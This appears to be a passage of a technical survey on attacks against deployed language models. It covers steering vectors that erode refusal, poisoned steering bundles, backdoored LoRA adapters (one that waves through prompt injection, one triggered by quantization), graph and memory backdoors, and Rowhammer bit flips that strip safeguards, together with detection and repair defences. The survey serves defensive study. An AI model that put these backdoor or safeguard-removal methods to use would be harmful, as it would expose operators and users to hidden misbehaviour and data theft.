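*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He et al., 2026) studies a similar problem. In its threat model, the developer chooses the vector for an ordinary business reason, and the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. One vector was meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced those refusals only from 2% to 0%, while it raised ASR on 400 plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. That was a poor trade, but it is not surprising that a vector meant to suppress refusals also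 suppressed the useful ones.

Their other vector, which made models answer in JSON (a format for structured data), is better evidence of accidental damage. In Llama 2 it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and ASR from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack that rewrites its prompts after seeing the answers, the same vector raised ASR from 77% to 89%. ASR also rose by four and six points under two other attacks, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two or three answers.

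Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage partly to changes in the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the probabilities that the original and steered models assigned to each token of a set of harmful replies, and found the largest differences at the beginning. A model writes one token at a time and tends to continue in the way it began, so making an apologetic opening less likely can change the entire answer. For example, if the JSON vector makes a reply open with a curly bracket, the reply can't open with "Sorry".

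The paper also examines how the model represents the request. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score wᵀh is high enough, where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering changes the score by m(wᵀv), which can push a harmful request below the threshold. If w is close to r, this is the same as the overlap explanation. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one late layer, 61% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58% under the JSON vector. The exact percentages don't mean much because t-SNE distorts distances. They are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector did more damage.

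The two papers' accounts are compatible. The overlap with r helps predict which vectors are dangerous, and the effect on early tokens suggests how the damage reaches the answer. Neither account lets an operator certify a vector without testing it. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, layers or strength changes.

### Can the damage be removed?

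Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the audit, later argued in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026) that the harm to safety can be separated from the useful effect. They still remove one direction from a steering vector, but they learn which direction to remove instead of using r. They search for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the intended effect changes and how many more harmless requests the model refuses.

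The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for plain harmful requests and six kinds of prompt attack, averaged across steering vectors for three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans).

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
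| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

In both Qwen models, ASR was lower with the repaired vectors than without steering. The worst case also improved greatly. For Llama, the most damaging combination of trait and attack had an ASR of 51% with the original vector and 51% after removal of the refusal direction, but the worst case with the repaired vectors was 8%. The repair also worked on the three of the six attacks that were not used in the search.

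On average, the repaired vectors still had 105% of their intended effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they raised the refusal rate by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with the unsteered model.

"Separable" slightly overstates the result, which depends on the limits built into the search. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect disappeared. Evidently, many directions that restore safety would ruin the vector or the model, and the method has to find one that doesn't. Li and Kasneci also chose the three traits that were easiest to steer. Still, the results are good evidence that steering doesn't have to cause accidental damage, at least in these models.

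A company that holds the weights could run this search on every vector it offers. The search needs examples of harmful requests, harmless requests and prompts that bring out the trait. The repair is less useful if customers can send their own vectors, because a malicious customer would have no reason to submit a repaired one.

### A poisoned vector that passes its checks

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, consider a publisher who designs a steering vector to weaken refusal. The target model is open-weight, so the publisher can read its weights, but they never touch the victim's copy. The publisher releases a bundle containing the vector, the contrasting texts, a recommended strength, and a certificate that the vector came from those texts. A careful user recomputes the vector, reads the texts, and tries the vector on harmless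 requests. If everything looks right, the user deploys it at the recommended strength.

The publisher cheats by altering the texts. Since v is an average over N pairs, changing one text's activations by δ changes v by only δ/N, or δ/20 with 20 pairs. But many small changes in the same direction add up, so the publisher chooses word substitutions that together shift v in the direction opposite to refusal.

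To keep these substitutions inconspicuous, the experiments let the publisher change at most five tokens in each text and required replacements to come from a list of inoffensive words, have embeddings similar to the originals, and keep the text reasonably fluent. The publisher also could not change the instruction that defines the advertised trait. Most changes were near-synonyms, such as "short" becoming "concise", though a few were odd enough to notice, such as "recipe" becoming "receipt". On average, the publisher changed about 120 tokens across 40 texts, roughly 6% of the tokens it was allowed to change.

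Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for four traits: answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold text. The poisoned vectors had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20–55% on plainly worded harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than clean vectors at the same strength. On harmless requests, they produced the advertised trait about as often as the clean vectors, and in two cases noticeably more often. One of the eight model and trait combinations, lowercase on Gemma, would have failed the user's trial anyway, because even the clean vector worked only 14% of the time.

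Recomputing the vector doesn't reveal the attack, because the publisher calculated it correctly. The certificate proves only that the vector follows from these texts, not how the publisher chose them, so a vector made from openly harmful texts would also be certified. The certificate does rule out a different attack, in which someone swaps the vector but leaves honest texts beside it.

Reading the texts more carefully doesn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a safety auditor, flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of the clean ones, and 11 of those 17 were versions of a single text. A publisher could run the same audit before release and replace any texts it flags.

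Removing the refusal direction from the vector worked far better, eliminating on average 82% of the difference in attack success rate between poisoned and clean vectors, with little effect on the advertised traits. The same operation had removed at most a quarter of the accidental damage in Li and colleagues' audit. The results probably differ because this publisher targeted the same direction that the defender removes, whereas accidental damage can come from any direction that affects refusal.

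A publisher who knows about the defence might try to keep the overlap small. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this for one trait on Llama, and the attack mostly failed. With the cosine capped at 0.10, it achieved only 3% of the original increase in ASR. But the publisher in that test still aimed at the same direction. Li and Kasneci's results suggest that other directions also weaken refusal, so a publisher who aimed at one of those might pass the check. Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test this, or any model larger than 8 billion parameters.

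A user could also examine the vector itself. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model that takes a direction in another model's activations and writes texts that strongly activate that direction. The user can check these texts by running them through the original model. Feng's method can identify the concepts behind steering vectors, but a poisoned formatting vector still mostly represents formatting, so it is uncertain whether the texts would reveal the hidden part.

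If the company in the running example installed a poisoned formal-tone vector, refusals would weaken for every customer who turned it on. The publisher would gain nothing directly, because someone would still have to ask the model for something harmful. The publisher could do this through a customer account.

### Steering hidden in the computation graph

An attacker who can edit the model file can add a steering vector that no settings page lists. Many deployment formats store a model's weights together with its computation graph, the list of operations that the software performs on them. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) added operations to this graph that use a stored vector to suppress refusal when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so this attack is a backdoor, unlike the poisoned bundle, which weakens refusal whenever its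 vector is on.

On a set of harmful requests, the trigger raised the attack success rate from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The extra operations slowed the models by about 1.2%, too little for most users to notice.

The attack does not change the original weights. A company that checks each weight matrix against the developer's published checksum would find no mismatch, because the check does not cover the new vector and operations. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, including the order of its operations, and comparing it with a public registry of trusted releases. In the running example, the same reasoning applies to the stored steering vectors, their permitted strengths and the plug-in that applies them, since changing any of these can alter the answers without altering the weights. A matching hash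 shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it does not protect against a backdoor that the publisher added before signing.

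## What can an attacker do through an adapter?

An attacker can put a backdoor into an ordinary adapter file, which standard serving software will load like any other. An adapter's contribution already depends on the input, so the backdoor can respond to a trigger phrase without the extra operations that ShadowLogic needed to make a steering vector do the same.

### How an adapter works

At each layer it modifies, an adapter changes the effective weights from W to

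W′ = W + sBA

W is the base model's frozen table of weights, with one row for each output and one column for each input. A has r rows and as many columns as W, while B has as many rows as W and r columns. The adapter's rank, r, is usually tiny compared with the dimensions of W. The scaling factor s sets the strength of the change. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) defines s as α/r, where α is a constant chosen by the adapter's creator. Training adjusts only A and B. B normally starts at zero, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide, so a new adapter changes nothing until someone trains it.

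In the simplest case the rank is one. B is then a single column c, A is a single row aᵀ, and the layer computes

y = Wx + s(aᵀx)c

This amounts to steering along c with a strength, s(aᵀx), that depends on the text. If aᵀx is close to zero for ordinary text and large for text containing a trigger, the adapter does almost nothing until the trigger appears. Most adapters have a higher rank and modify many layers, so a real backdoor can be more complicated.

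### How adapters reach a model

Anyone can publish an adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports hundreds of thousands of them on public hubs such as Hugging Face, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that no institution reviews them before people download them. Some systems also generate an adapter automatically from a document.

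Serving software keeps one base model in memory and applies the adapter each request needs. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that an operator can list adapters when starting the server, and each request then selects one by name, as if it were a separate model. *LoRA Serving*, from another serving program, SGLang, describes processing requests for different adapters in the same batch. Two customers can therefore use the same base model at once with different effective weights.

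Both programs can also load adapters while the server is running. vLLM can replace an adapter with a new version under the same name, a feature meant for reinforcement learning systems that update an adapter continually. A customer who requests an adapter by name cannot tell from the name that its weights have changed.

vLLM turns off run-time loading by default. vLLM's *Security* page states that it "is not a secure operation" and tells operators to allow only trusted administrators to use it. If an operator does turn it on, the server accepts the same API key for loading adapters as for ordinary requests. A customer who holds that key could then load an adapter, unless the operator blocks the loading address separately.

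Other documentation is less cautious. SGLang's page describes run-time loading without a security warning. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* explains how to load adapters from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face onto a cluster of servers. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to managing vLLM servers, lists the setting that vLLM warns about as required. An operator could easily follow such a guide without seeing vLLM's warning.

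In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for securing such servers, reproduced an attack by the security group originsec on a small Qwen model that could send email. With a 35-megabyte adapter attached, the model emailed confidential drug research to an outside address and then gave the user a normal answer. The email tool was a harmless stand-in. The demonstration used only four prompts, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Red Hat loaded the adapter through vLLM's run-time interface and unloaded it afterwards, which returned the server to its original state. A company that inspected the server later would find only the approved model, although the attacker would still have needed to put the adapter file somewhere the server could read it.

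Operators can also combine several adapters into one. In the simplest method, the combined weights are

W′ = W + w₁s₁B₁A₁ + w₂s₂B₂A₂ + …

where the operator chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Hugging Face's *Model merging* describes more elaborate methods that first discard redundant entries or resolve conflicting signs. Combining adapters doesn't reliably dilute a backdoor. *LoRATK* (2024) merged a backdoored mathematics adapter with a harmless programming adapter, and the harmful behaviour persisted. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle*, the defences that LoRATK tested were ineffective, and detecting backdoors that spread through merging remains an open problem. An operator who merges five adapters therefore has to trust five publishers.

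### A backdoored classifier

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* sets out the usual threat model for malicious adapters. The base model is public, and anyone can verify its files by hash. The attacker trains an adapter and can test it as much as they like before publishing it, but can't change the base model, the serving software or what other people type. The defender can read the adapter's weights and run it on any input, but doesn't know the trigger. Hashing the adapter doesn't help, because the attacker published it.

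The paper tested this threat model on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The adapter's advertised job was to detect prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions. The attacker wanted the adapter to label such text as harmless whenever the text began with a phrase citing a specific RFC, a type of internet standards document.

The attacker added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Up to ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. With 23, about 4% of the training set, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 92% over three training runs. With 25, it reached 100% in a single run. That adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as the clean adapter's, so a company that checked only accuracy would see no difference between them.

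The backdoor also responded to phrases that the attacker hadn't used in training. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number triggered it 90% of the time. Citations of other standards, such as ISO documents, triggered it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same structure. The adapter had evidently learned to respond to the letters "RFC", not to technical citations in general. An attacker can therefore vary the phrase, and a defender who tests citations of every standard except RFCs could miss the backdoor.

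This pattern didn't hold for every trigger or model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model responded to an ordinary word at the start of the phrase instead of the rare term. On Qwen, a different trigger phrase had a lower average attack success rate (79%), and the resulting backdoor didn't respond to any of the other categories of phrase. A defender can't predict from the attacker's phrase alone which part of it will become the trigger.

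Larger models may be easier to attack. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 58%, but they had no effect in the smaller model. The attack also worked better at higher adapter ranks. With 25 poisoned examples, ASR was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. An operator might therefore weaken some backdoors by accepting only low-rank adapters, but an attacker might be able to compensate with more poisoned examples.

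A backdoor is useful only if its trigger reaches the model. An attacker can easily get a trigger to a prompt-injection detector by including it in their own text, because the detector is built to read text from strangers. In Red Hat's demonstration, the victim's own confidential research set off the backdoor, so the attacker didn't have to send anything.

### Adapters that misbehave only on a quantized base

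The quantization attack by Li and colleagues in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* doesn't need a trigger phrase. It exploits a common practice: Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide suggests loading large base models in 4-bit or 8-bit form to save memory when using an adapter. The attacker chooses a class of inputs to target, and the adapter has to meet three conditions:

- With the full-precision base, it makes the correct decision on all inputs, including the targeted ones.
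- With the quantized base, it makes the attacker's decision on targeted inputs.
- With the quantized base, it still makes the correct decision on all other inputs.

The first two conditions require opposite decisions from the same adapter on the same text, so the difference has to come from the rounding. If a layer receives the same input x in both cases, rounding changes its output by

(Q(W) + ΔW)x − (W + ΔW)x = (Q(W) − W)x

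For a given input, rounding changes a single layer's output by the same amount with or without the adapter, because the adapter's contribution ΔW cancels. But the changed output becomes the input to later layers, and so changes what the adapter contributes there. The attacker trains the adapter so that these small differences add up to a different decision. In one task, the adapter moved the full-precision model's scores towards the attacker's choice without changing the decision, and rounding then moved them far enough to change it.

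Li and colleagues tested three tasks, each on a different open-weight model with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of targeted inputs for which the model made the decision the attacker wanted. Each range covers the five 4-bit quantization methods used to train the attack, and the last column shows the published adapter the attacker started from.

| Task | Malicious adapter, full-precision base | Malicious adapter, 4-bit base | Original adapter, 4-bit base |
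|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7% | 48–94% | 7–10% |
| Financial sentiment | 1% | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| Choosing a software function | 0% | 88–98% | 0% |

The 7% for content moderation reflects ordinary mistakes, since the original adapter had the same error rate on the full-precision base. The attack met the third condition less fully, because with one quantization method the function-choosing adapter also chose the function the attacker wanted on 14% of other inputs.

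The attack also worked on nine 4-bit configurations not used in training, with ASR ranging from 25% to almost 100%. ASR was only 12–16% on an 8-bit base, probably because finer rounding changes the weights less. Merging the adapter into the base before rounding reduced ASR to as little as 2% in some cases but left it as high as 98% in others.

The malicious adapter behaves well on the full-precision base, and the quantized base behaves well with the original adapter. The system fails only when the malicious adapter is used with the quantized base, so testing the parts separately can't establish that the combination is safe. In the running example, the feedback adapter changes every week, so a test of last week's combination doesn't cover this week's.

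Li and colleagues propose a paired audit, which runs the same labelled test inputs on the full-precision and quantized compositions. It groups the inputs by correct answer and counts the decisions that change from right to wrong. If any group has too many of these changes, the company rejects the adapter. The audit rejected the malicious adapters in 99–100% of trials. It wrongly rejected the original adapters in 4% of trials for one combination of task and quantization method, 1% for another, and none for the other thirteen. The trials used different samples of test inputs but only one malicious and one original adapter per task, so they provide little evidence of how often the audit would reject other harmless adapters.

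The attacker in these trials did not design the adapter with the audit in mind, but one who did could target a narrower class of inputs. For content moderation, the audit allowed errors on 12.5% of each group, so an attack on a topic that made up less than 12.5% of the unsafe test inputs could pass unless other errors pushed the group over the limit. A company can reduce this risk by testing sensitive topics as separate groups.

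### Backdoors in a gated memory

Some recent models have a built-in component that resembles an adapter. In Engram, a design by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the model looks up short sequences of tokens in large tables of learned values. It then adds a contribution to the activations that is roughly

g W_o e

Here e contains the values from the table, W_o is a learned matrix, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The model computes g from how well e matches the current activations. Since the lookup depends only on the tokens, the same phrase always retrieves the same values. An attacker who can edit the memory can therefore use a chosen phrase to trigger a harmful change in the activations.

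In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only this memory and the weights that connect it to the rest of the model. They first used a 14-million-parameter model that chose among five tools. The trigger produced the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for matched inputs without it, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, the trigger worked less than 0.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the backdoor works through the memory.

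Fogel and colleagues then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with a similar memory. This time they left the tables unchanged and modified only connecting weights, 0.019% of the model's parameters. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the trigger led to harmful answers 48% and 64% of the time, compared with at most 0.9% without it. They trained a separate backdoored model for each set, so a single backdoor might not do as well on both.

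The attack changes neither the backbone nor the computation graph, so a company that checks only those would miss it. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, the memory weights are in the same files as the rest of the model, so the attacker has to alter the released files. An attacker who can do that could also plant a backdoor in the full checkpoint, and a hash of all the files would reveal the change. If a developer distributes the memory separately, as Engram's design allows, an attacker could replace the memory alone, much as they could supply a malicious adapter.

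### Finding backdoored adapters

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to try possible triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* added 21 phrases, one at a time, to prompt-injection examples and measured how often the classifier labeled them harmless. A high average rate across the phrases suggested a broad backdoor, while a rate far above average for one phrase suggested a narrow one.

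The test covered 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. Both measures caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the phrases included citations of other RFCs. Without any RFC citations, one caught 25 and the other 26. Every adapter they missed had a weak backdoor from training on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Neither measure could flag a clean adapter, because the paper set each threshold just high enough to clear those same four. Even if a measure flagged none of four new clean adapters, its true false-positive rate could still be over 50%.

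Screening an entire hub this way would take a lot of compute, since someone has to run every adapter on many inputs. A detector that uses only the weights needs much less. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of an adapter's four attention matrices at one layer. Several of these measure how concentrated the weight change is in a single direction. The reasoning is that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as "if this word appears, give that answer", which an adapter can store in very few directions.

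They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters per model. None of the classifiers made a mistake on 50 new adapters of each kind. With only 50 harmless test adapters, however, the true false positive rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 harmless adapters.

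The tests were also easier than real screening. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. An attacker trying to evade it might leave the attention matrices unchanged. In the Qwen classifier, the backdoor was mostly in the feed-forward layers. Replacing the activations of one feed-forward matrix with clean ones reduced the trigger's success from 73% to 3%, while doing the same for an attention matrix made little difference.

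Weight statistics may also need recalibrating for every base model. In the Qwen classifier study, one statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. Behavioural probing worked at both sizes with the same thresholds.

Li and colleagues' adapters could be even harder to detect from their weights. In the moderation adapter, the attack changed the overall size of the update by only 0.2% and left the strength of its strongest direction unchanged. But these two statistics were the least informative of the five in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, so the other three might still reveal the attack.

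### Repairing adapters

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to suppress a backdoor without finding its trigger. They estimate the refusal direction with and without the suspect adapter, and find that backdoored adapters shift it more than a clean one does. LoRA-Patch then steers the last eight layers mainly along the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller correction for the adapter. The defender needs the trusted base model and a small set of harmful and harmless requests, and can build the patch in under 20 seconds.

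In tests on three models and five existing types of backdoor, LoRA-Patch reduced the average attack success rate from 74–78% to 39–50%. Many triggered requests therefore still succeeded, even though none of the attackers had adapted to the defence. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. All five backdoors were designed to make the model answer harmful requests, so the results don't show that strengthening refusal would stop a classifier from mislabelling text or an assistant from leaking data. Steering the model further towards refusal could also make it reject harmless requests, which a mathematics test would be unlikely to detect.

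Further training on clean examples barely helped in Huo and colleagues' tests. It worked much better against the quantization attack, where training on up to 256 trusted examples reduced average ASR to between 0% and 6%. Performance on ordinary inputs ranged from 1.5 points worse to 5.8 points better. The results probably differ because clean examples never contain a secret trigger phrase, so training has little chance to correct the model's response to it. In the quantization attack, the quantized base itself activates the backdoor, so correctly labelled examples of the targeted class expose the wrong decisions. Halving the adapter's scaling factor also weakened the quantization attack, but ASR was still 30% and performance on the sentiment task fell by 22 points.

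Fu and Gao study repairs that edit the adapter directly. They run instructions with and without a harmless ending, such as a polite "thank you", and find the main direction in which the adapter's output changes. They then remove that direction from B, as Glass and colleagues removed one from a layer's weights. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because B tends to amplify any change in the text along its strongest direction, and the backdoor often uses the same one. In their smallest Qwen model, the edit reduced ASR from 60% to 0% within seconds. It works less well if the backdoor is spread evenly over several directions, as Fu and Gao found in one other model. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to spread the backdoor this way deliberately.

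A backdoor can remain in an adapter even after repair has reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. When Fu and Gao retrained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples, a single pass restored ASR to 92–100% for most existing repair methods, including LoRA-Patch. The clean base model took two passes to reach 100%, so the leftover backdoor gave the attacker a modest head start. An adapter trained on a harmless task reached only 42% after two passes. With Fu and Gao's own improved repair, ASR was 0% after one pass and about 43% after two.

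This second attack requires influence over the adapter's later training. A publisher normally loses that influence once someone else has downloaded the adapter. If the company in the running example kept training a repaired adapter on customers' documents, an attacker could regain it by becoming a customer. Training a replacement on trusted data would be safer, if the company has enough.

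## What can an attacker do by flipping a few stored bits?

Another tenant on a server the company rents may be able to change the model's loaded weights by disturbing the memory that holds them. Unlike a malicious adapter, this attack doesn't require the company to install anything.

### How a memory fault changes a weight

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over disturbs the cells in nearby rows, and if a cell's charge changes too much before the next refresh, its bit flips. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

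For a decade, Rowhammer mainly concerned CPU memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, the kind of processor that runs most language models. On the GPU tested, a flip took at least 12,300 activations of a single memory row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds.

The attacker flips bits in the victim's data by reading their own nearby memory very fast, without ever writing to the victim's memory. To do this, they have to run a program on the same machine, with data in the same bank (section) of a memory chip as the weights. This can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one GPU while each customer's data stays in its memory. The program needs only ordinary user privileges, but someone who can only send prompts to the model can't control memory reads in this way. Most memory cells resist flipping,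 so the attacker has to find weak ones and get the model's weights stored in them.

A flip changes only the copy of the model in memory. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for an exponent e, and ten for a fraction f, called the mantissa. The value is normally

(−1)ˢ × (1 + f/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

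Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, use the example of a weight of about −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Here s is 1, f is 768 and e is 11. Flipping one bit gives very different results depending on which bit it is:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10938 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | −0.10944 |
| Highest mantissa bit | −0.07813 |
| Lowest exponent bit | −0.05469 |
| Sign bit | 0.10938 |
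| Highest exponent bit | −7,168 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, that one weight can then contribute more to an output than all the others combined.

Lin and colleagues physically flipped bits in five image classifiers and confirmed that the damage depends on which bit is flipped. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, while flips in the mantissa reduced it by at most 0.02 percentage points. These figures are for the most damaging of 50 placements of each flip, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

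Integer formats limit the damage from one flip. An 8-bit integer weight stays between −128 and 127 times a scaling factor. In the running example, where the company rounds weights to 4 bits, a flip can move a weight by at most eight quantization steps. Integer formats rule out the enormous jump that can come from flipping the highest exponent bit of a floating-point weight, but they don't make the model safe.

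### General damage

An attacker's easiest aim is to make the model useless. In a comparison in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), an earlier attack called SBFA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to zero on three tests by flipping one bit. The company running the model would soon notice and could fix the problem by reloading it.

Other attacks do damage that is harder to recognise. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lowered a model's performance while keeping its language natural, so users might take wrong answers for ordinary mistakes. With one to four flips, *BitHydra* (2025) made models give answers of the maximum length to over 90% of prompts, which would raise the company's computing costs and slow the service for everyone.

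Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the victim's exact weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only the architecture and has a public model that shares it. The attacker uses that model and any public data to choose which positions to flip in the victim's model. The search takes about half the memory of earlier methods because it doesn't compute gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output.

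In simulations on models with 4-bit weights, flipping between one and 24 bits reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests to about the level of guessing. A single flip lowered Llama-2-7B's score on a broad knowledge test from 39.5% to 23.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Reducing Mistral-7B to about the level of guessing took 24 flips. Results for 8-bit models were similar, so rounding the weights offers little protection against this kind of attack.

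### Changing chosen answers

Guo and colleagues' attack, TFL, is meant to change a model's answers to selected prompts without changing its other answers. It requires the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and it stops after 50 flips. The tests targeted the questions "Who was the first US president?" and "What is the highest mountain?" The attack succeeded if the model gave false answers chosen in advance, such as William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo.

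TFL changed both answers with three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Those false answers were already fairly plausible outputs for the model. Making Qwen answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" instead took 32 flips and left its accuracy on school mathematics at 60%, compared with 81% after the attack with plausible answers.

The side effects seem larger than the paper's description of "almost no or minor degradation" suggests. With 8-bit weights, the three models scored 36–52% on a trivia test after TFL, compared with 61–71% after PrisonBreak, an attack with a different aim. Unless PrisonBreak improved their knowledge, TFL lowered each model's score by roughly 20 points or more, though differences in test procedure could explain part of the gap. Results on two target questions are also weak evidence about whether an attacker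 could change, for example, how an assistant summarises one company's contracts.

Almalky and colleagues also tested a targeted version of their attack, which needs some test data but still not the victim's weights. They tried to make models get questions wrong when the correct answer was option C. Two to ten flips raised error rates on those questions from 17–26% to 90–100%. A model that guessed at random would get 75% wrong, so this is much cruder control than making a model name a particular mountain.

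### Weakening safeguards

PrisonBreak makes models answer harmful requests while keeping them useful for everything else. In simulations on ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, Coalson and colleagues raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 9% to 90% by flipping 5 to 25 bits. Average accuracy on ordinary tests fell by 2.3 percentage points. After the flips, neither the attacker nor any other user needs a special prompt to get harmful answers.

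For comparison, Coalson and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the models' weight matrices, the kind of edit Glass and colleagues used. That edit changed 4.6 billion weights on average and reached an attack success rate of 80%. PrisonBreak had a higher average success rate and changed at most 25 weights.

The two attacks also seem to work differently. In one model that Coalson and colleagues examined, harmful requests produced nearly the same activations along the refusal direction after PrisonBreak as before it. The model apparently still represented the requests as ones to refuse, but answered them anyway. A company that monitored only that direction could miss the attack.

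### How much the attacker has to know

Invisible Hands assumes that vulnerable positions carry over between models with the same architecture. The reported tests mostly support the narrower conclusion that the same flips damage a model on many tasks. They do not show that flips found in a public model work on a privately retrained version.

Coalson and colleagues directly tested whether bit positions found in one model also work in another, but only for weakening safeguards, not for general damage. Each row below gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the second model using bit positions found in the first.

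| Positions found in | Flipped in | What the models share | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before its last training stage | Tulu3-8B | All but the last stage | 8% | 70% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Architecture and initial training | 1% | 49% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Architecture only | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Training methods, not architecture | 14% | 16% |

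The attack transferred well only when one model descended from the other or both came from the same initial training. Sharing an architecture was not enough. This still puts the company in the running example at risk, because it serves an open-weight model and the attacker can download the original.

### Simulated and physical flips

Changing bits in a file on a researcher's own computer shows what would happen if an attacker could flip exactly those bits. It doesn't show that a real memory chip has weak cells in the right places. Almalky and colleagues didn't use hardware faults to flip bits, so Invisible Hands provides evidence of how flipped bits affect models but doesn't test whether an attacker could flip them in real memory.

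Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million flippable bits on a machine with DDR3, an old type of memory, and describe using Rowhammer to make the flips that TFL selected. They don't report separate results for the attacked models on that machine. The machine had 8 GB of memory, but an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it is hard to see how the 16-bit models could have run from that memory.

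PrisonBreak has much stronger physical evidence. Coalson and colleagues attacked five language models on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, and reached attack success rates of 69–91% with 19 to 25 bit flips. They found only ten flippable bits in the part of the memory they searched and used two of them. The platform moved idle models out of GPU memory and back, so the same two bits could corrupt different weights each time. The demonstration also relied on error correction being off and on two customers sharing the GPU, so it would not work on every cloud server.

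The number of known weak cells has since grown enormously. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare five attacks on the A6000, all with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000 | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host computer |
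| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host computer |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host computer |

GPUThor also affected the A4000, A4500 and A5000, with up to 377,552 flips per GB on the A5000. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

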